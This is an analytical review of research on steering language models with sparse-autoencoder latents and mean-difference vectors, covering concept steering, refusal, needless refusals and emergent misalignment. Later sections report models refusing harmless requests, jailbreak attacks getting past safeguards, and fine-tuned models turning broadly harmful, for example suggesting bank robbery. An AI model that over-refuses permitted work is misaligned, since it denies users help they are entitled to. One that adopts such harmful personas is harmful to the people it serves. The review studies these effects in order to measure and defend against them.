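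In a first test of the output score, they counted how often tokens from L appeared in steered continuations of 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random did not change the average. However, the output score and the count both depend on the tokens in L, so the test mostly shows that a latent that makes a word likely after one prompt also does so after others.

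### How much the filter gained

AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks the steered text for the concept named in the label. Arad and colleagues ran the 1,000 concept-latent pairs for layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, then dropped pairs whose latent had a low output score. The table compares their results with the original AxBench scores.

| Method | Run | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
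| Latents, no filter | New | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, output score ≥ 0.0001 | New | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Latents, output score ≥ 0.001 | New | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Latents, output score ≥ 0.01 | New | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Latents, output score ≥ 0.1 | New | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Latents | AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Mean difference | AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

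They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, based on the ratio of their filtered scores to the original AxBench scores, which is 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so the rest of the gain was already present before filtering.

Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores differ from AxBench's because of different instructions or an unstable judge. They drew new instructions and replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, but they also changed the order of the calculation. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean.

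Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept. Their ratings for concept, instruction and fluency are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). In AxBench, both answers score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives (1, 1, 2), whose harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2, although neither answer did what the user wanted. Averaging first cannot lower the score, so it probably explains some of the gap between the two runs.

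This makes the comparison with the supervised methods unreliable. If the filter had improved the original AxBench scores by the same factors, latents would have scored about 0.36 at layer 20 and 0.17 at layer 31, slightly above the scores for the mean difference and far below those for ReFT-r1. This estimate is rough because the factors might not carry over to the original scoring.

The result stated for layer 20, 90.7% of the best representation-based method, also contains a small error. That figure is the ratio to LoRA's score (0.546 / 0.602), but ReFT-r1 scored higher, and the ratio to its score is 86.7%. The abstract of the published version of *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the results match existing supervised methods.

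Filtering raises the average only by leaving out latents that steer badly, which also drops their concepts. The supervised scores cover all 500 concepts at each layer, including any that are hard for every method. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts were left after filtering. In their sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of latents, and high output scores are rare around layer 20, just before the midpoint of the 42-layer model. The score of 0.546 may therefore be an average over a small share of the concepts.

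The output score is most useful as a warning. It takes about six seconds per latent to compute on one GPU and needs no examples of the concept. If a latent scores low, a user may do better with another latent for the same concept, if the dictionary has one, or with another method.

### Other tests of the output score

*From Input to Output* (2026) tested filtering by output score, using the same scoring for every method. The researchers took 500 pairs from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, where the unfiltered average was 0.140, and plotted the average score against coverage, the share of pairs that a filter keeps. They compared the output score with their own filter, in which a language model reads descriptions of what activates each latent and how the latent affects the output. The area under the curve was 30.5% higher for their filter than for the output score, and 23.2% higher than with no filter.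 This implies that the area for the output score was about 6% lower than with no filter (1.232 / 1.305 = 0.94).

A benefit at the strictest levels of coverage could be hard to see in an average over all levels. The output score also doesn't depend on the concept's label, so a latent that reliably produces the word "hair" gets a high score even if its label is about fashion.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found a clearer benefit from selecting latents by output score. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ran an AxBench-style test on 100 latents from each. Selection raised the average steering score by 71% to 80%, depending on the model. The scores with and without selection come from the same procedure, so these gains are better evidence for the output score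 than the comparison with the original AxBench figures.

They proposed a simpler measure, the change in token confidence. It compares the probability of the model's most likely next token before and after amplifying the latent:

change = log(highest probability before / highest probability after)

If amplification raises the highest probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is log(0.25), or −1.39. The researchers look for large changes in either direction, whichever token is involved.

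| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their measure improves on the output score by 52.52% on average, but the improvements in their table are 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of 30%. The 52.52% seems to be a difference in percentage points. Their measure raised the unselected scores by 128% on average and the output score raised them by 75%, a gap of about 53 points.

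Even 30% is probably too high. For each SAE, the researchers tried several cut-offs, some keeping only one to five latents from each end of the ranking, and reported the set that steered best. With sets this small, the best of several will look good partly by luck. They used sets of the same size for the output score, but that size had been chosen because it worked best for their own measure.

Their main question was whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They measured interpretability by how well automatic descriptions of the latents predict which new passages activate them. Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering score was 0.298. This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the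 sparsest SAEs, with around 50 active latents per token, and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the latents that steer best. But they correlate interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection (tau = −0.07), not with the steering score after selection. An SAE that starts with a high score has less room for a large percentage improvement, so this correlation is weak evidence about whether interpretable latents steer better after selection.

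### Labels from people instead of a language model

Researchers can use the output score to reject a latent, but not to correct a wrong label. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen addressed the labels by using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for the latent that best matched each tag, using 11 forums on subjects from cooking to physics.

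A latent counts as detecting a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The researchers try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the best. Let TP be the number of tagged posts the latent detects, FN the number of tagged posts it misses, and FP the number of untagged posts it detects by mistake. The match between latent and tag is the calibrated F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

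w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.001. With w = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score, which is higher for common tags than for rare ones even if the latent detects both equally well. The weight w corrects for this by treating every tag as if it appeared on one post in a thousand.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are tagged "baseball", which makes w about 10. One latent detects 80 of the tagged posts and 20 untagged ones. Another detects 50 tagged posts and no untagged ones. The first has the higher ordinary F1 score, 0.80 against 0.67, but its calibrated score is only 0.42, while the second's stays at 0.67. The calibrated score strongly favours latents that are rarely active on untagged posts. It also favours a high threshold, so that posts that mention baseball in passing don't count as detections.

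The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. They clamped each latent at 20 strengths, chose one strength per latent by cross-validation on 20 instructions, and scored the answers with AxBench's method. They ran the test on Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. They had used layer 32 to develop the procedure, so layer 17 is the cleaner test.

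On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. In one published example, the researchers clamped a latent for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. Its answer, "Bonsoir" with a reminder to drink responsibly, scored 1.5. When they used a latent for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this full marks for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, so the overall score was 0.

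As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random latents with Neuronpedia labels through their own setup and got results close to AxBench's. Their instructions, judge and clamping procedure therefore can't account for the improvement over AxBench's original scores.

The latents' higher scores are partly due to easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia labels, probably because the model handles "baseball" better than a long description of mixed technical terms. Prompting still scored higher than the latents overall, but most of the gap in the concept rating closed, so the latents' remaining disadvantage seems to be mainly in fluency and following instructions.

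LoRA and the mean difference would presumably have improved on simpler concepts too, but their scores in the comparison come from AxBench's original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't compute mean-difference vectors for the tags, although they had enough data, with at least 50 positive posts per tag (against 72 positive texts in AxBench) and many more negative ones. Their results show that well-labelled latents steer much better than AxBench suggested, but don't show whether they steer better than a mean difference on the same concepts.

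The 50 pairs are also the best matches between tags and latents, so a user whose topic has no close match can't expect the same performance. The method may not transfer to other models either. The researchers tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with a public set of SAEs and failed to steer the model well.

### Why detection worked this time

Calibrated F1 measures only how well a latent detects a topic. In AxBench, choosing latents by detection (the SAE-A method) had not improved steering. But when Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents by calibrated F1 alone, without the output score, steering performance fell only modestly.

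The difference may come from how the two methods measure detection. SAE-A scores a latent by its highest activation anywhere in a text, so it can select a latent that responds to a single telling word. Calibrated F1 with a high threshold requires the latent to be active through much of the post, as topic latents more typically are. SAE-A also has to return a latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the strongest matches. Their selection helped somewhat even without the new labels, since the latents it picked beat random ones when both groups kept their Neuronpedia labels.

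Other scores based on activations can be badly wrong. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared such scores with the measured effects of steering. Among directions selected by the size of a statistical coefficient, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. For 21% to 50% of the pairs, depending on the model, the coefficient had the wrong sign, so relying on it would have meant steering the wrong way. Attribution, which estimates how the output responds to a change in the latent, predicted the effects of these directions better.

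### Neighbouring latents

Another difficulty is that SAEs often split a concept into several narrower latents with similar decoder directions, which researchers call feature splitting. A method that ranks latents by how differently they activate on positive and negative examples may then pick one of these latents and miss the others.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tried to recover the missing latents. They steer with a hundred or more latents at once, which the studies above do not. They take the top latents from an existing ranking as a core, then add the latents from a larger pool whose decoder directions are most similar to those of the core, keeping the total number fixed. Each added latent gets a weight equal to its similarity to the closest core latent.

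The tests covered four ranking methods and three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and answering from a supplied passage when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Adding neighbours gave small but consistent gains. It helped in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, by 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. On Gemma 3 12B, it helped in 11 of 12.

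To support the method, Liu and colleagues compare the latents with the direction of a linear probe trained on the same examples. The highest-ranked latents were usually the closest to the probe, but some low-ranked ones were just as close. They infer that latents close to the probe steer about equally well, whatever their rank. They didn't test this by steering with the latents one at a time, so the evidence is only correlational. The probe is also an odd standard for steering, because steering with it on Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of non-toxic text only from 62.5% to 63.5%.

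Latents with similar directions don't always have similar labels. When the goal was to reduce toxicity, a latent labelled as strong frustration or anger had a neighbour labelled as profanity, with a cosine similarity of 0.20 (identical directions would score 1). A latent labelled as medical test results had a much closer neighbour, at 0.44, but that neighbour's label was about punctuation. Either the latents in the second pair share something that their labels miss, or similar directions in the dictionary don't reliably indicate similar meanings.

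A latent's neighbours may also affect how strongly it must be steered. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering latents with many close neighbours changes a model's refusals at much lower strengths than steering isolated ones. The likely reason is that a push along one direction also moves the activation along every similar direction. This supports tuning the strength for each latent. It also means that steering a latent with many close neighbours could have more side effects.

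### Is this still unsupervised?

Arad and colleagues present SAE steering as an unsupervised method that competes with supervised ones. It is fair to call their own selection unsupervised, because the output score needs no examples of the concept, and they chose the steering strength by counting tokens from the latent's list and checking fluency. The only description of the concept comes from the automatic label.

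Jørgensen and Hansen call their pipeline supervised. They use posts that people have tagged to find the latent that stands for baseball, much as one would use labelled posts to compute a mean difference. The dictionary is still trained without labels, but the choice of vector depends on them. A user who has to collect 50 labelled texts to find a latent loses much of the convenience that a ready-made dictionary offers over contrastive vectors.

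Selecting a latent requires less information from labels than computing a mean difference does, because the directions already exist. Picking one latent from a dictionary of 131,000, the size Jørgensen and Hansen used, takes only as much information as 17 yes-or-no answers.

The fairest way to compare the two methods is to give both the same labelled examples. Liu and colleagues did this, though they used many latents at a time. On Gemma 2 2B, the mean difference succeeded in 42.5% of sentiment cases, and the best latent selection with neighbours succeeded in 50.5%. When the supplied passage contradicted the model's training, the two were nearly equal, at 60.3% and 60.1% respectively.

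## Reasoning, instruction following and refusal: steering behaviour instead of topic

AxBench mostly tests whether steering makes a model mention a topic, and a vector can do that by making a few words more likely. Reasoning step by step, answering in a required format and refusing a harmful request are behaviours that can involve almost any words. In October 2025, Xie compared a latent with a mean-difference vector on reasoning and formatting, and neither was consistently better. Each refusal study described here tested only one kind of direction, so these studies provide better evidence about side effects than about which kind steers better.

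### Choosing one latent for a behaviour

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) uses the same pairs of prompts for both methods. For mathematics, one prompt in each pair contains only the problem, while the other puts eight worked examples before it. These examples spell out each step to encourage the model to do the same, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The prompts with examples are the positive ones for the mean difference. For instruction following, the prompts differ in whether they end with an instruction, such as to answer only in German.

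To find a latent, Xie lists the most active latents at the last token of each prompt and counts how often each one appears. Many of the top latents respond to punctuation or document structure. In the instruction-following tasks, a latent labelled as references to API requests ranked in the top five almost everywhere, with or without the instruction. This is probably because the ranking measures how active a latent is, and much of the activity at the end of a prompt relates to its format. Xie therefore discards latents that also rank highly on the prompts without the instruction. For JSON answers, this left three of the top five, two of which had labels that mention JSON.

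Subtraction doesn't always identify the right latent. For mathematics on Gemma 2 2B, the two top-five lists shared no latents, so subtraction removed nothing and a latent for punctuation and sentence endings stayed on the list. Xie steered with the second-ranked latent, labelled as mathematical expressions. On Gemma 2 9B, the top remaining latent was supposedly about automotive diagnostics, and it steered less well than a lower-ranked one for scientific algorithms. Choosing a latent therefore depended partly on trial and error, whereas the mean difference gives only one vector per layer.

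### A strength that decays token by token

With a constant strength, the latent often made the model repeat a single word, as in "Since Since Since". Xie's solution is to steer hard at the start of the answer and then reduce the strength with every token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t is the number of tokens generated so far, α is the initial strength, and ω and k control how quickly it falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, 119 for the second, 50 for the third and about 3 for the ninth, so the vector mainly affects how the answer begins. In Xie's tests, k values of 3 and 4 worked better than 1 and 2.

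Xie presents the decay as a remedy for repetition in SAE steering and does not say whether the strength of the mean-difference vector also decayed in the mathematics tests. If it stayed constant, those tests compared two schedules as well as two directions. The instruction-following tests used no decay for either method.

The tuning may also have favoured the latent. When Xie varied k on the 9B model, the best scores were 52.16% on one dataset (k = 3) and 70.80% on another (k = 4). The main comparison reports these same scores, so Xie seems to have chosen k separately for each dataset using the results it reports.

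### Mathematical reasoning

Xie tested the base versions of both models on four sets of word problems. GSM8K problems take several steps, while those in ASDiv, MAWPS and SVAMP are mostly simpler. The vectors came from layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model. The table gives the percentage of answers that contain the correct number anywhere in the text.

| Model and method | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
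|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no steering | 5.8 | 49.2 | 56.4 | 39.7 |
| 2B, mean difference | 13.0 | 50.3 | 58.2 | 42.2 |
| 2B, the word "If" | 16.4 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 42.3 |
| 2B, latent | 18.9 | 56.0 | 69.5 | 43.5 |
| 2B, the word "Since" | 18.4 | 56.3 | 69.7 | 44.2 |
| 2B, eight examples | 27.3 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| 9B, no steering | 22.4 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 64.7 |
| 9B, mean difference | 58.7 | 74.7 | 82.9 | 56.0 |
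| 9B, the word "First" | 58.2 | 73.6 | 83.3 | 57.4 |
| 9B, latent | 52.2 | 76.9 | 85.5 | 70.8 |
| 9B, the word "to" | 51.6 | 76.8 | 85.4 | 68.3 |
| 9B, eight examples | 69.7 | 82.7 | 95.3 | 80.6 |

The latent scored higher than the mean difference in seven of the eight comparisons, by between 1 and 15 points. The exception was GSM8K on the 9B model, where the mean difference scored 6.5 points higher. Under a stricter test that counts only the last number in each answer, the same method scored higher in each comparison.

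However, the single-word results suggest that the vectors did little more than change how the answer began. The mean difference consistently made the 2B model start with "If" and the 9B model start with "First". Xie got similar scores by putting a suitable word at the start of the answer instead of steering. On the 2B model, "Since" came within 0.7 points of the latent on every dataset. Much of the latent's lead over the mean difference on that model therefore comes from starting the answer with "Since" instead of "If".

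This is to be expected when the strength falls so quickly, since most of the steering is applied to the first few tokens. It also means the test is closer to AxBench's vocabulary tests than it first appears. Supplying eight worked examples still gave the best results on every dataset.

### Instruction following

Xie tested instruction following in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. In most tasks Xie left the instruction out, so the vector alone had to produce the required behaviour. The steering strength was 2 for the mean difference and 200 for the latents.

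Xie concludes that the two methods perform equally well on this benchmark. They did so in most of the ten languages tested, but not in the three formatting tasks:

| Required format | Mean difference (%) | Best latent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 97.6 | 43.9 |
| All lowercase | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| All uppercase | 65.5 | 81.6 |

Each of these test sets had only about 80 to 90 questions, but the differences for JSON and uppercase are too large to be due to chance. For comparison, when given the instruction without steering, the model produced lowercase text in 80.0% of cases and uppercase in 70.1%.

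Every answer began with "fastjson" when the mean-difference vector for JSON was used. Adding that word to the prompt worked less well than using the vector, so the vector seems to have done more than supply an opening word, unlike in the mathematics tests. A JSON answer has to keep its structure to the end, and this vector had a constant strength throughout.

The uppercase latent also shows how little a label can reveal about a latent's steering effect. Its label was about rules and restrictions in user agreements, which often contain passages in capitals. The two lowercase latents had labels about audio production and punctuation. Someone searching the labels for "uppercase" or "lowercase" would have missed all three.

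Steering with latents failed when the instruction was to include a particular word. The ten most active latents were almost the same with and without the instruction, so there was no obvious one to steer with. Steering with the mean difference doesn't depend on a single latent representing the whole change, and Xie cites earlier work in which this method had some success on the same task.

Xie's comparison is fairer than many because both methods used the same prompt pairs and layer. But the conditions were not fully equal, since Xie tried several latents for some tasks and may have used a decaying strength only for the latent. The tests also don't show how either vector affects unrelated abilities.

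### Amplifying a refusal latent

Refusal is a better test of side effects, because a model should refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already received safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the model's sixth layer. Among the latents that were active while the model refused a harmful request, they chose one that reliably increased refusals when amplified. Arad and colleagues later used the output score to judge latents by their effect on the output in much the same way.

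The table shows the results on Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless requests, along with accuracy on two tests of general ability.

| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

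Clamping the latent to 10 increased refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 points without steering, 50 at strength 10 and 28 at strength 12. Clamping made the model refuse more often in general, but did not make it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Steering also protected against Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns. The attack's average success rate fell from 56% to 33% at strength 12. A system prompt reduced it to 29%, with almost no loss on MMLU or GSM8K.

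The steered model lost accuracy on the general tests because it gave more wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its benchmark answers. On MMLU, for example, the model chose option C far more than any other. Amplifying a latent for Western philosophy caused similar or larger losses, and the model then named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from pushing the activations hard along one direction, whatever concept it represents.

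Weaker steering reduced the model's general ability much less. Clamping two refusal latents to 5 cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 54% to 8%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 4.6 points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. But a different attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded 82% of the time with one latent clamped to 6. Its success rate fell to 41% with the latent clamped to 10 and to 10% at 12, but at 12 the model lost much of its general ability.

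An initial test on Llama 3.1 8B gave the same pattern. Refusals rose from 60% to 80% on harmful requests and from 3% to 12% on harmless ones, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a mean-difference vector on either model, so their results can't show whether one would have done less damage.

### REINS: weakening the harmful answer as well

Strengthening a model's tendency to refuse may not be enough if it is already well on the way to a harmful answer. For each harmful prompt, *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) estimates which latents support the beginning of the unsteered model's answer and sets them to zero. It also adds activation to a fixed set of refusal latents during the first eight tokens.

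To find the refusal latents, the researchers compare each latent's average activation in three kinds of text:

refusal score = average in refusals − max(average in ordinary answers, average in harmful answers)

They then weight this score by layer and by the kind of text that activates the latent. The score is a contrastive difference of means, calculated for each latent instead of each coordinate of the residual stream.

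For the main test, Ding, Xu and colleagues built GUISE, a dataset of 900 harmful requests plausibly disguised as, for example, fiction or professional work. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. The researchers revised unsuccessful disguises using feedback from tests on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, so this model's high rate of harmful answers partly results from how they built the dataset. They set aside 300 harmful prompts for evaluation and compared REINS with random latents and with three existing SAE methods, which they adapted to the task.

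| Method | Harmful answer (%) | Clear refusal (%) | Unusable text (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| Random latents | 90.4 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 48.0 |
| SAE-SSV | 78.4 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 48.0 |
| CorrSteer | 43.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 46.3 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| REINS with gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2.3 | 49.9 |

The remaining answers were safe but did not clearly refuse. Counting unusable text separately matters, because a model that produces gibberish would otherwise look safe. About a fifth of the answers under Refusal-SAE and CorrSteer were unusable.

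The random-latent control is weak. It sets 14 random latents to zero, but only 128 of the 20,480 latents in each layer are active on an average token. A random latent is therefore active on only about 0.6% of tokens, and zeroing it has no effect on the rest. The control shows that zeroing random latents doesn't produce refusals, but it doesn't test whether an equally large change in a random direction would. A better control would also add random latents at REINS's strength.

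The Refusal-SAE baseline is named after the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who amplified a refusal latent. The baseline instead suppresses latents that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, so its poor score is not evidence against their method. None of the baselines is a mean-difference vector in the residual stream, so the experiment compares only ways of using a dictionary.

REINS also reduced harmful answers on three existing sets of harmful requests, from between 49% and 57% to below 7%. The improvement on GUISE was smaller for Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model. Harmful answers fell from 82% to 52%, and unusable answers rose from 0.3% to 8%.

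The multiple-choice scores understated the side effects. In open-ended conversation, the Qwen model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.3 to 3.2, and its success rate at following IFEval instructions roughly halved. Refusals of the harmless counterparts in GUISE rose from 3.7% to 22.3%.

To avoid these problems, the researchers added a gate that switches REINS on only for prompts that look harmful. The gate compares the latents active on a prompt with the difference between average latent activations on harmful prompts and on other prompts. With the gate, the MT-Bench score returned to 7.2 and the refusal rate on the harmless counterparts fell to 4.7%.

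The gate's accuracy on GUISE weakens the case for steering. It opened on 99.3% of the harmful evaluation prompts and only 4.3% of their harmless counterparts. A system that returned a standard refusal whenever the gate opened would refuse nearly all the harmful prompts, whereas REINS with the gate refused 62.7%. Steering could still be useful where the gate is less reliable, such as on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

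### Reducing needless refusals

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tests whether steering can reduce these needless refusals while keeping the necessary ones. It covers the mean difference, a linear probe, ReFT-r1, a vector trained to make helpful answers more likely, and partial orthogonalisation, which tries to separate needless refusals from justified ones before changing anything. Goyal and Daumé left out SAEs, citing AxBench's results and evidence that dictionaries often lack a clear latent for refusal.

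Steering can be specific in three ways, each avoiding a different kind of side effect. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, which here is the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that the related behaviour survives when the inputs change, for example to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

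The table shows the mean difference before and after steering. Safety is 100 minus a harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
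| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Reducing needless refusals also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, mainly when the requests were disguised with jailbreaks. On jailbreak prompts, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of the five methods and four models. On plain harmful requests, the change in safety ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5, and the significant losses were all on the two Llama models.

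Safety fell even though the researchers tried to protect justified refusals. They included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of desired behaviour, and chose a steering strength that increased answers to harmless requests without increasing answers to harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé report similar results without the extra examples. Partial orthogonalisation reduced safety less than the mean difference did on all four models, but still by 9 to 25 points.

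The models' activations suggest why plain requests were such a poor guide. In Qwen, harmful requests with a jailbreak lie much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do. If the jailbroken requests are near the boundary between refusing and answering, steering towards answering can move them across it while plain harmful requests are still refused. This explanation is plausible but far from proved, because it rests on a two-dimensional plot. Tuning the vectors on known jailbreaks might help, though Goyal and Daumé warn that the protection may not extend to new ones.

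General abilities declined much less than in the refusal experiments with latents. The only significant losses came from the trained vector on Qwen, which cut MMLU accuracy by 29 points. But this doesn't show that contrastive vectors have smaller side effects than latents. Goyal and Daumé steered different models, away from refusal rather than towards it, and chose a strength that balanced the target behaviour against safety. O'Brien and colleagues also found only small losses at low strengths. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of vector to the same model, at strengths that change refusals by the same amount.

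## Harmful personas after fine-tuning: a mean-difference vector and a dictionary latent

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, can give a model unintended harmful traits. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks GPT-4o for ten ways to get money quickly. The original model suggests freelance work and selling valuables. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggests robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model to do one narrow thing wrong makes it harmful on unrelated subjects.

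Two studies from 2025 used steering to investigate harmful personas that appear after fine-tuning. One started with a named trait and built a mean-difference vector for it. The other started with a model that had already become harmful and searched a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for latents whose activity had changed. The vector is more direct when the trait is known in advance. The dictionary search linked the harmful behaviour to sarcasm as well as malice, and a search for malice alone would probably have missed the link to sarcasm.

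### A vector for a named trait

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and other organisations, automate the construction of a contrastive vector. The user supplies a trait's name and a short description. A language model then writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, which tell the model under test to show or avoid the trait, and forty questions designed to elicit the trait.

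The model answers half of these questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers keep only the answers that followed the prompt, with scores above 50 for the positive set and below 50 for the negative set. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, compute the mean-difference vector v at every layer, and choose the layer where steering works best. The main tests cover evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

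Like other mean-difference vectors, v can capture more than the trait. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) warns that a misalignment direction computed in a similar way from 50 pairs of answers may also capture content and style.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to study fine-tuning. They subtracted the average activation before fine-tuning from the average afterwards and measured the size of this shift along v. The shift along v correlated strongly with how much of the trait the fine-tuned model showed. Subtracting v from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU.

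Adding v during fine-tuning preserved MMLU accuracy better. The researchers add v rather than subtract it because it supplies the push towards the trait that the data would otherwise train into the weights. When they stop adding it after training, the push disappears.

Later experiments support using contrastive directions here, but show that the useful range of strengths can be narrow. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), mean-difference vectors made models broadly harmful, most severely at moderate strengths. In one test, strength 1 produced little misalignment, and average coherence was 94 out of 100. At strength 5, average coherence was 4, and only 4 of 313 answers passed the coherence threshold.

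Reversing misalignment can be harder. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) takes the top singular vector of 500 paired differences. Unlike PCA, this method doesn't subtract the mean first, so the vector can still reflect the average difference. Subtracting that vector from a misaligned model raised the share of aligned answers only from 55% to 64%.

### Ranking latents by the change after fine-tuning

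In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) started from the harmful behaviour instead of a named trait. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice in one of eight fields. To measure misalignment, they asked 44 open-ended questions and used a grader to check the answers for malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts. The original model scored 0% on this test.

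Their SAE has 2.1 million latents and comes from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. For each latent, they computed

Δᵢ = (average fᵢ in the fine-tuned model) − (average fᵢ in the original model)

where fᵢ is the latent's activation and both models receive the same prompts. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and numbered each latent by its rank.

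A large increase in a latent's activation doesn't show that the latent causes the behaviour, so the researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. The added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation at that layer. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The table shows the ten latents with the strongest effects.

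| Rank by increase | Theme of the latent | Misalignment after amplification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | 57 |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | 43 |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | 38 |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 23 |
| 340 | "What not to do" | 15 |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | 9 |
| 401 | Other fiction and narration | 8 |
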